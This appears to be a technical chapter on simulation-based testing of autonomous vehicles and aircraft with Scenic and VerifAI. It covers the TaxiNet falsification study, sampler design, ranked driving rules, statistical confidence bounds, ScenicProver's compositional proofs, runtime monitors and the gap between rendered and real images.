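An active sampler has to change its distribution during the search, which an ordinary Scenic program does not allow. For the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues therefore added external parameters, the values that a program leaves to an outside sampler. A shortened taxiing program in current syntax might contain:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
param hour = VerifaiRange(6, 18)
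ego = new Plane at (VerifaiRange(-8, 8), Range(0, 2000))
```

The first line selects the cross-entropy sampler, which chooses the hour and the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline. Scenic still draws the distance along the runway at random. For each scene, Scenic first gets the sampler's values, then treats them as constants and samples the rest of the program as usual, including the requirements.

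An engineer can therefore keep realistic distributions for some parameters and search over others. The researchers suggest drawing the colours of two cars from real statistics and letting Bayesian optimisation choose the distance between them. But combining sampling with search makes the scores noisier. In the taxiing program, a run with a given hour and offset could pass at one point on the runway and fail at another.

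Without the first line, VerifAI would use Halton sampling, its default for external parameters. So replacing `Range` with `VerifaiRange` changes how Scenic samples a value even if the author selects no search method. An author who already suspects a cause of failure can start cross-entropy sampling from a prior. For example, writing `VerifaiParameter.withPrior(Normal(15, 1))` for the hour would concentrate the first scenes around 3 pm.

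### Testing TaxiNet

Boeing developed TaxiNet for a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. A conventional, handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering command. The flight simulator X-Plane rendered the images and simulated the aircraft's motion.

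Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The results were qualitatively the same, and the published figures come from this second round.

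The scenario program had six semantic parameters. Three set the aircraft's starting position and heading, and the others set the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The time was drawn uniformly from 6 am to 6 pm. Two thirds of the scenes had no rain, and in these all six types of cloud were equally likely. The rest had between 25 and 100 per cent rain and only the types of cloud that can produce it. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. Fremont and colleagues chose these ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds, which ruled out failures caused by an unrecoverable starting position.

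In over 4,000 random 30-second runs, TaxiNet satisfied the property in only 55.2 per cent and left the runway altogether in 9.1 per cent. Failures were common enough to find by random sampling, and the hard part was explaining them.

#### The runway crossing and the shadow

The researchers plotted the robustness value against each parameter. Along most of the runway, the starting point made little difference. But between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, the typical value fell to around −30, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the crossing hid the centreline and the edge markings. Starts in this stretch make up 7.5 per cent of the program's scenes, so the crossing may account for most of the runs in which the aircraft left the runway.

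The plot for time of day showed good results in the late morning and consistent failures in the early morning, which the researchers attributed to dim light. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. The brightness of the clear sky could not explain the 2 pm result, because the network did very well at noon, when the light was brightest.

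The researchers then compared images from different times. The aircraft's own shadow appeared shortly after noon and moved across the image during the afternoon. Clouds made it much fainter. The shadow would explain why the system failed on clear afternoons, but so might anything else that changes with the position of the sun.

To test the explanation, they wrote a program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, varying only the time of day by Halton sampling. They ran the test twice in X-Plane, once normally and once with shadows switched off, which would be impossible on a real runway. The score fluctuated strongly throughout the afternoon with shadows on, but the fluctuations disappeared with them off. Because only the shadows differed between the two runs, this is much stronger evidence than the correlation in the first plots.

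Other failures occurred at good times of day and far from the crossing, often because the aircraft started at an extreme angle or a long way from the centreline.

#### Network or controller?

The controller could also cause a run to fail. To check, Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the simulator's true values in place of the network's two estimates. The system satisfied the property every time, so they concluded that the network's errors had caused all the failures.

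The test also confirmed that each failing scene could be passed, as the researchers had intended when they chose the ranges. The substitution shows that this controller works when its inputs are correct, so improving the network is one way to remove the failures. It does not prove that the controller was as good as it could be, since one that smoothed its inputs or ignored sudden jumps might have handled some of the same errors.

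### Retraining TaxiNet

The simplest remedy was to retrain the network on new images from the scenario program, keeping the number of images and the training settings the same. The researchers tried this with random and Halton sampling. For a third network, they changed the program to produce more starts near the crossing and at the beginning of the runway, where the retrained network also had difficulty.

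| Training images | Property satisfied (per cent) | Left the runway (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2 | 9.1 |
| New random scenes | 82 | 3.9 |
| New scenes, Halton sampling | 83 | 0.6 |
| New scenes, mostly from the crossing and the start | 86 | 0.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the first step, which did not use what the researchers had learned about shadows or crossings. They sampled the training images from the same program as the test scenes, so the network had seen the full range of times and weather. It performed consistently throughout the day and under every type of cloud. The diagnosis of the crossing added only the last few points.

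If each figure for the three retrained networks comes from about 4,000 runs, chance alone could explain the difference between 82 and 83 per cent, but not the fall from 3.9 to 0.6 per cent in the share of runs that left the runway. The researchers report results for one network of each kind, so we don't know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

The specialised network's program drew half of the starting points from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, up from a fifth, and 10 per cent from the stretch between 400 and 1,200 metres, down from 40 per cent. With this network, the aircraft now rarely left the runway at the crossing, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. Over the rest of the runway, however, the network did worse than the other two retrained networks. The researchers think a larger training set might help.

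They wrote the specialised program by hand, but a search could have found nearly the same one. Starting from the general program, they used cross-entropy sampling to test the first retrained network in about 1,200 runs. By the end, the sampler assigned a probability of about 79 per cent to starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, 16 per cent to starts between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, and 5 per cent to starts in the first 200 metres. They had already identified the same places from the plots.

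#### When extra images made it worse

Fremont and colleagues also tried to improve the first retrained network without starting again. They enlarged its training and validation sets by 20 per cent and trained it for another 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The success rate rose from 82 to 85 per cent when the added images came from the general program, stayed at 82 per cent when they came from the distribution that cross-entropy sampling had learned, and fell to 73 per cent when they showed the runway crossing.

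The numbers do not support the explanation that the network saw too many crossings. The extra images came from the stretch between 1,350 and 1,550 metres and raised that stretch's share of the training set to 25 per cent. The successful specialised program took the same share of its images from this stretch, since it drew half of them uniformly from a range twice as long that included it.

The two experiments differed in other ways. The specialised network learned from all its images from the beginning, whereas the network that got worse had already been trained on the general set. The specialised network also kept the general validation set, which engineers use to judge a network during training, while the other network's validation set had extra crossings. Either difference could have mattered, and the experiments do not separate their effects. In the SqueezeDet experiments, by contrast,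 adding images of a rare case did not worsen performance on ordinary scenes. An engineer who adds failures to a training set should therefore run the whole closed-loop test again, with some extra general images as a comparison.

Even the best version failed in 14 per cent of runs. Fremont and colleagues call this clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

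### Faster searches and several properties

Closed-loop tests take a long time. At real-time speed, 4,000 runs of 30 seconds take about 33 hours. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021), Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues extended the toolkit to run several simulations at once. They tested it on seven traffic situations in CARLA, based on a list of typical pre-crash situations from the US road safety agency. With five simulations in parallel, VerifAI completed between 2.7 and 5 times as many runs in half an hour. The toolkit now includes this feature.

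They also added a sampler that is less likely to concentrate on one failure. It treats each bucket as an arm of a slot machine whose payout is unknown, a standard problem in statistics called the multi-armed bandit. After t runs, the sampler gives bucket j the value

Q(j) = μ(j) + √(2 ln t / T(j)),

where μ(j) is the share of runs from that bucket that failed and T(j) is the number of such runs. For each parameter, it chooses the bucket with the highest value. Suppose that after 100 runs, one bucket has produced 30 failures in 60 runs and another has produced none in 5. The first has a value of 0.5 + 0.39 = 0.89 and the second has 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the sampler tries the second bucket again despite its clean record. As the number of runs from a bucket grows, this bonus shrinks and the failure rate matters more.

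In the seven traffic situations, the bandit sampler found more failures than Halton sampling. It found slightly fewer than cross-entropy sampling, but they were more varied. This makes it a sensible choice for an engineer who doesn't yet know how many different problems to expect.

The same researchers looked for runs that violate several properties at once. In their test, the ego car and five other vehicles drive towards a junction, and each of five properties requires the ego car to stay at least 5 metres from one of the others. The engineer can rank the properties in a rulebook, a graph in which an arrow from one property to another means that the first is more important. The engineer can also leave some pairs unranked.

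The bandit sampler tracks the worst violations found so far under this ranking and favours the buckets that produced them. With a ranking and parallel simulation, it found runs that violated all five properties, but without a ranking it found runs that violated at most four. When the researchers combined the five into a single property that counted as violated only if all five were, cross-entropy sampling found no violations, probably because positive scores do not change that sampler. The combined score is the highest of the five values, so it stays positive until the ego car has come too close to every vehicle, even in a run that violates four of the properties.

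In *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*, Chang, Xu and colleagues point out a disadvantage of keeping only the worst violations. Suppose there are five ranked rules and the search has found a run that breaks the lower four. If it then finds a run that breaks only the top rule, the sampler discards what it had learned about the other four.

Chang and colleagues instead give each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules that rank below it. A run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. In the example, the first run has an error value of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 and the second has 16. The second still counts as worse, because each rule outweighs all the rules below it combined, but both runs influence the sampler's next choice. This sampler had a higher average error value than the bandit sampler in eight of ten comparisons.

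Priorities can also change during a run. If something blocks the lane far ahead, a car should obey the rule against crossing the centreline. Close to the obstacle, avoiding a collision becomes more important, and once the car has passed it, the collision rule no longer applies. Chang and colleagues therefore divide each run into segments, each with its own ranking of the rules and its own sampler. In the first segment of this example, 31.3 per cent of the sampled runs broke a rule, compared with 5.7 per cent when one fixed rulebook guided the search.

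#### Ranked driving rules in ScenicRules

*ScenicRules* applies these ideas to a complete set of 19 driving rules, which cover topics such as collisions, staying on the road, distance to other road users, speed, progress and comfort. There are more than 10^35 ways to rank 19 rules, so the benchmark sorts them into seven groups and ranks the groups. An engineer can adapt the ranking without comparing every pair of rules. For an ambulance on duty, she might put progress above staying on the correct side of the road.

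The researchers checked their ranking against driving trajectories that people had compared in pairs. The ranking agreed with the majority preference in about 81 per cent of cases. A typical individual agreed with the majority in 84 per cent, so a much better result may not be possible.

Some of the disagreements came from the rules themselves. In one scene, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The rulebook ranked a trajectory that swerved away from them higher, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had created the problem. The exact wording of a rule also mattered. When the researchers required only the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's ranking changed for 69 pairs of trajectories.

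The benchmark contains 200 scenarios of ordinary traffic and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. The researchers generated 30 runs of each scenario with a bandit sampler. They tested both a conventional planner that follows a given path and a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists. The error value ranges from 0 (no rule broken) to 1 (every rule broken).

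| Scenarios | System | Runs that broke a rule (per cent) | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Planner | 76.6 | 0.127 |
| Ordinary traffic | Trained policy | 96.9 | 0.134 |
| Near-accidents | Planner | 99.3 | 0.470 |
| Near-accidents | Trained policy | 96.5 | 0.252 |

The share of runs that broke a rule is a poor guide here, because it includes runs that broke only a comfort rule. In the near-accidents, this share is almost the same for the two systems, but the planner's average error value is nearly twice the trained policy's, so the rules it broke were more important. In ordinary traffic, the trained policy broke rules more often, but the average error values hardly differ.

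The error value reflects the order of the rules rather than the amount of harm, because the weights double from one rank to the next. An average of 0.470 therefore does not mean that the planner was nearly twice as dangerous as the policy. The results also provide little information about perception, since the planner follows the path it receives. To test a camera network with these rules, an engineer would have to put the network in the loop and then substitute true positions, as in the TaxiNet study, to find out which violations the network caused.

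### How a search goes wrong

An active search can spend most of its time on one problem. When cross-entropy sampling put 95 per cent of TaxiNet's starts between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, it found plenty of failures, but nearly all involved the crossing. Chance results in the first few samples can also determine which problem the search settles on. VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification* gives this sensitivity as the reason for the bandit sampler.

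Besides changing the sampler, the engineer can exclude a failure once she understands it. For example, requiring the aircraft to start at least 200 metres from the crossing would move the search elsewhere. She should keep the original program for the final test, though, because the system still has to cope with the crossing. Counting distinct kinds of failure as well as failing runs also helps. *ScenicRules* reports the number of different combinations of broken rules, and found two kinds of failure in a scenario where an oncoming car turns left. In one run the ego car failed to give way and collided, and in another it swerved and ended up on the wrong side of the road.

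Rejected scenes cause a less visible problem. If the sampler picks values that break a requirement, Scenic never simulates the scene and returns a default score of 1. Positive scores have no effect on the cross-entropy sampler, so it does not learn to avoid such scenes. If the buckets it samples most often contain mostly invalid scenes, it will keep wasting attempts on them.

For other active samplers, according to the source code, the program's author should choose the score given to rejected scenes. The default of 1 could mislead Bayesian optimisation. The highest possible score in the TaxiNet tests is 1.5, so a rejected scene would look like a very safe run, and the search would avoid the surrounding region. That region often contains the most difficult scenes, which tend to be close to the limits of what the requirements allow. For example, cars are hard to detect when they almost overlap,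 but a scene in which they do overlap is invalid. A strongly negative score would be worse, because the search would treat invalid scenes as failures and generate more of them. A score near the average of recent valid runs seems safer. Better still, the author can rewrite the program so that few scenes break its requirements.

Finally, a search may find faults in the simulator instead of the system, because it looks for low scores whatever their cause. If a simulator's physics occasionally throws a car sideways when it starts too close to a kerb, an active sampler may find that position and keep returning to it. Milder quirks can also make results misleading. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25 per cent, so their program starts there. If they had allowed lower values, the error table would have listed some runs as rainy when their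 images were dry.

Substituting true positions catches some of these faults. If a run still fails when the controller has perfect information, the network is not the only cause, and the engineer should look at the controller, the physics and whether the failure was avoidable in that scene. This check misses faults in the images. A car with a missing texture disappears from the camera's view but not from the simulator's list of positions, so the run succeeds with true positions and the network appears to be at fault. To rule this out, someone has to look at the images from the failing run, or render the same scene in another simulator and check whether the system still fails.

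## What the test runs prove

A single run that violates the property proves that a failure exists. Runs on scenes drawn independently from the program's distribution D can show, with a stated confidence, that the failure rate is below a certain value. No number of runs can show that every scene the program allows is safe.

Falsification is enough to prove that a failure exists, but a search that finds nothing may simply have looked in the wrong places.

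Showing that a system is safe in every scene a scenario program allows would require a proof. Fremont and colleagues note that the system and the scenario program together form a closed program, and that one could potentially prove properties of it. For a camera-based system, the proof would have to cover the renderer and the neural network, but the tools treat the simulator as a black box, which they can run but not analyse. Random sampling can't replace a proof because it can miss rare failures. If one scene in 100,000 causes a failure, 1,000 random runs have a 99 per cent chance of missing it.

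### Counting clean runs

Suppose the system satisfies its property in a fraction p of the scenes drawn from D. If the runs are independent, all n of them pass with probability pⁿ. After n clean runs, an engineer who wants confidence c can rule out every value of p that would have made this result less likely than 1 − c. The smallest remaining value satisfies pⁿ = 1 − c, so her lower bound is

p = (1 − c)^(1/n).

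This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for a test without failures. For 1,000 clean runs and 95 per cent confidence, it gives 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.997, so the engineer can claim a success rate of at least 99.7 per cent. Solving for n gives the number of clean runs that a claim needs, n = ln(1 − c) / ln p:

| Claimed success rate (per cent) | Clean runs for 95 per cent confidence | Clean runs for 99.9 per cent confidence |
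|---|---|---|
| 99 | 299 | 688 |
| 99.9 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 99.99 | 29,956 | 69,075 |

Raising the confidence level takes fairly few extra runs, but each further nine in the success rate takes ten times as many. With runs of 30 seconds, as in the TaxiNet study, 69,075 runs take 24 days on one simulator at real-time speed. A success rate of 99.99 per cent still allows an average of one failure in every 83 hours of simulated taxiing.

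If k of the n runs pass, the bound is the value of p at which k or more passes would have probability 1 − c. One failure raises the number of runs needed for the claim in the bottom right of the table from about 69,000 to about 92,000.

The confidence level describes the method, not the particular system. An engineer who repeated the whole test many times at 95 per cent confidence would get a correct lower bound at least 95 per cent of the time.

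### Runs that do not count

The calculation assumes that every run has the same probability of passing and that no run influences another. Adaptive samplers break both assumptions. Their results usually overstate the failure rate, but they can also understate it. If a sampler's model wrongly predicts low scores in a region without failures, the sampler may use 900 of its 1,000 runs there, and passing every run is then only weak evidence about the other scenes. The bound does not apply to Halton sampling either, because its points are not random.

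An engineer should therefore search first, fix what she finds, and then test on a new set of independent scenes, whose number she has to decide in advance. Suppose a system fails in 0.3 per cent of scenes and she starts again whenever a batch of 1,000 contains a failure. Each batch has a 5 per cent chance of containing no failures, so she has a 40 per cent chance of getting such a batch within ten attempts, and it would seem to support a success rate of 99.7 per cent. ScenicProver, the tool described below, fixes the number of tests beforehand to avoid such problems.

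### Changing the program's weights

The bound also applies only to the distribution that generated the scenes. If a program sets one scene in ten at night, 1,000 clean runs include about 100 at night. The full 1,000 runs support a success rate of 99.7 per cent, but the night runs alone support only 97 per cent.

If the engineer then changes the program so that half the scenes are at night, she can still make a weaker claim. Night scenes are now five times as likely, and all the failures might happen at night. The failure rate could be up to five times as high, so the bound drops from 99.7 to 98.5 per cent. In general, if no scene becomes more than w times as likely, the failure rate grows by a factor of at most w. Adding a requirement that only a tenth of the old scenes meet can make those scenes ten times as likely, so the bound drops to 97 per cent. If the new program allows scenes that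 the old one excluded, the old runs provide no evidence about them.

### Combining tests with proofs

Vin and colleagues developed ScenicProver to learn more from a limited number of runs. The tool divides a system into components, gathers evidence about each, and derives a bound for the whole system. They published the paper in November 2025 and have since revised it.

A component has declared inputs, outputs, sensor readings and actions, and it may have internal state. Its inside can be readable code or a black box such as a neural network. Its contract consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G. For example, the braking system contains a filter that can override the throttle, and its contract guarantees

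```
always ((next dist) <= p_buffer_dist + abs_dist_err)
    implies ((next modulated_throttle) == -1)
```

The filter brakes fully whenever the measured distance is at or below a safety buffer plus the permitted measurement error. A run satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption does not. A contract that assumes rain can therefore have a success rate of 90 per cent simply because nine runs in ten are dry, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the assumption held.

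ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence:

- **Tests.** The tool draws independent scenes from a Scenic program, simulates them and calculates the Clopper-Pearson bound.
- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof that the contract holds in every possible run, and the proof checker Lean 4 verifies it. This works only for components written in a small part of Scenic, without loops, so it doesn't cover neural networks.
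- **Assumptions.** The user states a success rate and a confidence, perhaps from a manufacturer's specification or a separate test.

Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound p with a confidence c. ScenicProver combines two of them by the following rules:

| Operation | Purpose | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Replaces a contract with a weaker one that follows from it | p, unchanged |
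| Composition | Joins the contracts of connected components | p₁ + p₂ − 1 |
| Conjunction | Requires two contracts on one component, each under its own assumption | p₁ + p₂ − 1 |
| Strong merge | Gives both guarantees when both assumptions hold | p₁ + p₂ − 1 |
| Weak merge | Uses one contract where A₁ holds and another elsewhere | a·p₁ + (1 − a)·p₂, where a is the probability of A₁ |

The formula p₁ + p₂ − 1 covers the worst case, in which the two components never fail in the same run. If one works in 99 per cent of runs and the other in 98 per cent, both work in at least 97 per cent of runs. The confidences multiply, so two pieces of evidence, each with 99.9 per cent confidence, give a combined confidence of 99.8 per cent.

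In practice, ScenicProver uses a simpler form of weak merge that does not need the value of a. When it draws a scene that satisfies the assumption of a proven contract, it counts a pass without running the simulation. It simulates the other scenes and calculates one bound from all the scenes. This saves time only if the tool can check the assumption from the starting scene, as it can when the assumption is about the weather.

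### The braking case

Vin and colleagues apply the tool to the emergency braking system with a radar, a laser, a camera and a median filter. The car must always stay more than 5 metres from the one in front. The contract assumes, among other things, that the car starts at rest and outside the safety buffer.

The perception component must report the distance to within 0.1 metres throughout a run. The researchers assume that the radar does this if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser does it in two of the program's weather types. A Lean proof about the median then covers perception in the roughly 35 per cent of scenes where both conditions hold. The researchers also prove that the safety filter brakes when it should, and assume, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that full braking slows the car as specified in at least 99 per cent of runs.

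ScenicProver compares this analysis with one that simulates every scene. Each analysis had eight hours of simulation. The table leaves out runs that the paper lists as rejected.

| | Every scene simulated | Proven scenes skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Scenes counted as passes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Perception failures | 220 | 197 |
| Measured success rate of perception (per cent) | 93.88 | 96.43 |
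| Lower bound for perception (per cent) | 92.55 | 95.59 |
| Lower bound for keeping the distance (per cent) | 91.55 | 94.59 |

The last row follows from the composition rule, which for the right-hand column gives 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59 per cent, at a confidence of 99.8 per cent. According to Vin and colleagues, skipping the proven scenes gave a stronger bound in 15 minutes than simulating everything did in eight hours.

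The bound of 94.59 per cent is 5.41 points below 100 per cent. Perception failures account for 3.57 of those points and the assumption about the brakes for 1 point. The remaining 0.84 points come from the limited number of runs, so a much longer test would hardly raise the bound, and a larger increase would require better sensors.

The two columns also conflict. If perception never failed in the proven scenes, both analyses should give about the same success rate, because they use the same scenario program and the same perception contract. But direct testing measured 93.88 per cent, with a margin of about 1.3 points, while the other analysis gives a lower bound of 95.59 per cent. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. One possibility is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes failed to meet its guarantee in conditions where the proof relied on it, but the published counts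 are not enough to tell whether this happened. An engineer using this method should also simulate some of the proven scenes to check the proof's assumptions.

### Comparison with testing the whole system

The runs in the left-hand column tested only whether perception was accurate to within 0.1 metres, as the assurance case in the appendix shows, although Vin and colleagues describe the column as testing the system as a monolith. The result in this column, too, depends on the assumed 99 per cent for the brakes. A test of the whole system would check whether the car stayed more than 5 metres from the one in front. Many distance errors above 0.1 metres would do no harm, so such a test might have given a higher bound than either analysis.

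The second case compares testing alone with testing combined with proof. A drone flies along a wall in wind and must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, but move closer if it is far from either. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera-based method called visual-inertial odometry. In eight hours, the researchers tested the complete drone in 1,752 runs and found no failures. This gives a lower bound of 99.61 per cent on the probability that the drone meets these requirements, at 99.9 per cent confidence. They then used Lean proofs, together with assumptions about the sensors and the drone's response to commands, to cover the 53 per cent of scenes with good satellite reception and limited wind. In the same amount of time, they simulated 1,738 of the remaining scenes, again without a failure, and the bound rose to 99.81 per cent.

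The proofs covered about half of the scenes, which roughly halved the largest possible failure rate, from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent. To lower it to 0.01 per cent with the same number of simulations, the proofs would have to cover about 97.5 per cent of the scenes.

The gain also depends on the assumptions being exactly true. The drone's proofs rely on three assumptions, one for each of the two position estimates and one for the drone's response to commands. If each failed in one scene in a thousand, the rules in the table would give about 99.65 per cent, hardly more than testing alone gives.

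Writing the proofs may become easier. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, while Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks each proof, so if the AI makes a mistake, Lean rejects the proof and no false guarantee results. Someone still has to check that the contracts match what the engineer intends.

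### Limits of the result

Neither case tests a neural network on images. In the braking case, the camera's reading is the true distance plus a little Gaussian noise, so the simulator renders no picture for it. The drone's visual odometry is its true position plus errors. When they fail, the radar tends to report too large a distance and the laser too small a one, so if both fail, the median is usually the camera's reading. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the noise represents a real camera's errors. ScenicProver could test a real network as a black box, but rendering images would probably mean fewer runs in the same time.

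The rules also require the pieces of evidence to be independent of each other, although the components themselves may fail together. This requirement matters little when there are only a few pieces. If two bounds each hold with 99.9 per cent confidence, both hold with at least 99.8 per cent confidence even without independence, and multiplying the confidences, which assumes independence, gives almost the same figure. With twenty bounds at 95 per cent, multiplying gives 36 per cent, but without independence the guaranteed confidence is zero.

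All the evidence must also apply to the same distribution of runs. If the manufacturer measured the brakes on a dry track, the 99 per cent may not hold for a program with rain and snow. In a closed loop, the distribution also depends on the system. Vin and colleagues say an advantage of components is that an engineer has to retest only those she has changed. This works for proven contracts, which hold in every run. But a new controller may bring the car into situations that the old one avoided, and then the earlier perception tests no longer represent what the car's sensors will encounter.

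Vin and colleagues claim soundness only for finite runs of the simulated system. Extending the bound to a real road requires evidence about how the simulator differs from the road.

### Monitoring the conditions during operation

A bound is of little use if the system leaves the conditions the program describes. A runtime monitor watches the system in operation and raises an alarm when those conditions no longer hold or a failure seems likely. A simpler and more trustworthy controller, or a person, can then take over.

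Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, show how to learn such a monitor from a scenario program. They used the TaxiNet program to run 500 simulations, in which the aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. They then reduced each run to what an aircraft could observe reliably, such as the weather and the time of day. They advise against using the camera image or the network's output, since these may be wrong exactly when the monitor has to raise an alarm.

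The monitor also has to predict trouble early enough for someone to act, so the researchers labelled each moment by what happened later. They skipped five time steps and marked the moment safe if the property held in at least eight of the next ten. They then trained a decision tree on these labels, giving missed dangers more weight than false alarms.

The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, which agrees with the earlier finding that the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. But the aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where black skid marks covered the centreline. A second monitor also used information about skid marks. It handed over control after ten time steps on a marked stretch and handed it back once the aircraft left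 the stretch.

Torfah and colleagues illustrate the improvement with example runs, so the size of the effect is unclear. The safe controller was only a simple imitation of a human pilot. On a real aircraft, information about skid marks would have to come from a source other than the suspect network, such as a runway survey.

A monitor that always raises an alarm would prevent every failure of the network but make the network useless. In *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) therefore measured the share of runs with an alarm as well as the share with a violation. He used Scenic to simulate a car that must avoid a parked one, in three scenarios of increasing complexity. The monitors kept violations very low with a stable alarm rate in simple scenarios, but overfitted and raised far too many alarms in more complex ones. *Learning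 Monitor Ensembles for Operational Design Domains* (Torfah, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) combines several decision trees, which Cluitmans says decide by majority vote or with a multi-armed bandit method.

Many conditions are still difficult to observe, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that not every verified property can be monitored directly in operation. One response is to define the conditions on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network produces from an image. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) does this for rules such as one that a robot must not drop an object before reaching a deposit box. The monitor then needs no separate module to recognise each object, but it depends on another learned network.

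A learned monitor should also be tested as part of the system. The engineer can draw new scenes from the program, run the system with the monitor on, and calculate a bound for the combination. She cannot reuse the runs used to train the monitor, because it has already adapted to them. The decision tree will also classify snowy scenes even if the program never generated any, so she should add a direct check that the measurable parameters are within the program's ranges.

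No monitor can check the program's probabilities from a single scene. One night drive, for example, is consistent with a program that sets one scene in ten at night. Only records from many journeys can show that half take place at night. The engineer then has to lower her claim by the factor of five calculated above or test again with the new weights.

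## Measuring the gap between rendered and real images

All the results so far concern rendered images, whose detail comes mostly from the simulator rather than the scenario program. Engineers can measure how much this affects a network's performance by testing it on rendered and real versions of the same scenes.

### What the program leaves to the simulator

The simulator renders meshes (3D shapes) from its own library, such as the 13 car models in the Grand Theft Auto V study.

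The simulator also handles materials and light transport. A material model determines how much light a surface, such as wet asphalt or dusty rock, reflects in each direction. Light transport covers shadows, reflections and light that bounces from one object onto another. X-Plane's light transport produced the aircraft shadow that misled TaxiNet.

A virtual camera turns simulated light into pixels, but it may not reproduce the blur and distortion of a real lens, or the noise and loss of detail in very bright areas that come from a real sensor. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022) traces the gap between rendered and real images to phenomena missing from either the camera model or the 3D model of the environment. An engineer can improve every scene at once by improving the camera model, but must correct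 the environment model one object or material at a time.

The weather a simulator renders may not match its weather setting. X-Plane, for example, seemed to draw rain only above a setting of about 25 per cent, while another simulator might show drizzle at a lower setting.

Some features need extra software to render. In the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues drew a tyre mark on the runway with a custom X-Plane plug-in, but removed the mark because it had a negligible effect on the network. That result applied only to the kind of mark the plug-in drew, since the aircraft often left the runway at skid marks in Torfah and colleagues' simulations.

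### Content and appearance

The gap has two parts. The content gap is a difference in which objects appear, where they appear and how often. For example, a program may put two cars in every scene when the real road usually has nine. The appearance gap is the difference between rendered and real images of the same scene.

Editing the program can close the content gap if the simulator has the right objects and follows the program, but either condition can fail. Editing could not add to the game's 13 car models or remove the pedestrians that the game added to Kim and colleagues' junction scenes. The appearance gap remains even when the scenes are well chosen, and reducing it requires better models, materials or rendering.

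To measure the two parts separately, an engineer needs three error rates for the same network:

- A, on real images;
- B, on rendered copies of the scenes in those images;
- C, on rendered scenes from the scenario program.

The total gap is then

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C),

where A − B is the effect of appearance and B − C the effect of content. Suppose the network misses 6 per cent of cars in real images, 9 per cent in the rendered copies and 6 per cent in the program's scenes. An engineer who compares only A and C sees no gap. In fact the rendering makes cars harder to detect, and the program compensates by generating easier scenes. If she then edits the program to match real traffic, the simulated error rate will rise to 9 per cent and no longer match the real one.

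*NeuralSRender* (2026) shows the effect of appearance on training by redrawing videos rendered in the CARLA simulator with a learned generator, which keeps the underlying scenes the same. A YOLOv8 detector trained on the original videos reached an average precision of 35.1 per cent on real photographs, counting a box as correct at 50 per cent overlap. Training on the redrawn videos raised this to 40.6 per cent. The improvement comes from appearance, unless the generator also added or removed objects.

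A change in appearance can also help one task and harm another. When the generator received only the depth of each pixel as a guide, detection fell to 30.9 per cent, below the result for the original videos. But the average overlap of a network that labels every pixel by object type rose from 32.4 to 37.4 per cent. Engineers therefore have to measure the appearance gap for the task their network performs.

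### Rebuilding real scenes

The most direct test of appearance is to rebuild the scene of a real photograph in the simulator, render it from the same viewpoint and run the network on both images. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, did this with photographs of rocks in an artificial lunar landscape. They wanted to know which of two material models, Principled and Hapke, gave more realistic images for a rock detector.

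They first matched each rock in the photograph to its rendered copy. This was harder than it sounds, because the two viewpoints differed slightly and some rocks that were in shadow in the photographs were visible in the renderings. An algorithm searched for the shift and stretch that best aligned the two sets of rocks. For each rock, the researchers then took the detector's best box and calculated its overlap with the true box, from 0 to 1. The score for a material model is the average absolute difference in overlap between the real rocks and their copies:

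IPD = average over all pairs of |overlap in the photograph − overlap in the rendering|.

A YOLOv5 detector trained on real photographs gave 0.2256 for the Principled model and 0.3152 for the Hapke model, so the Principled images were closer to the photographs for this detector.

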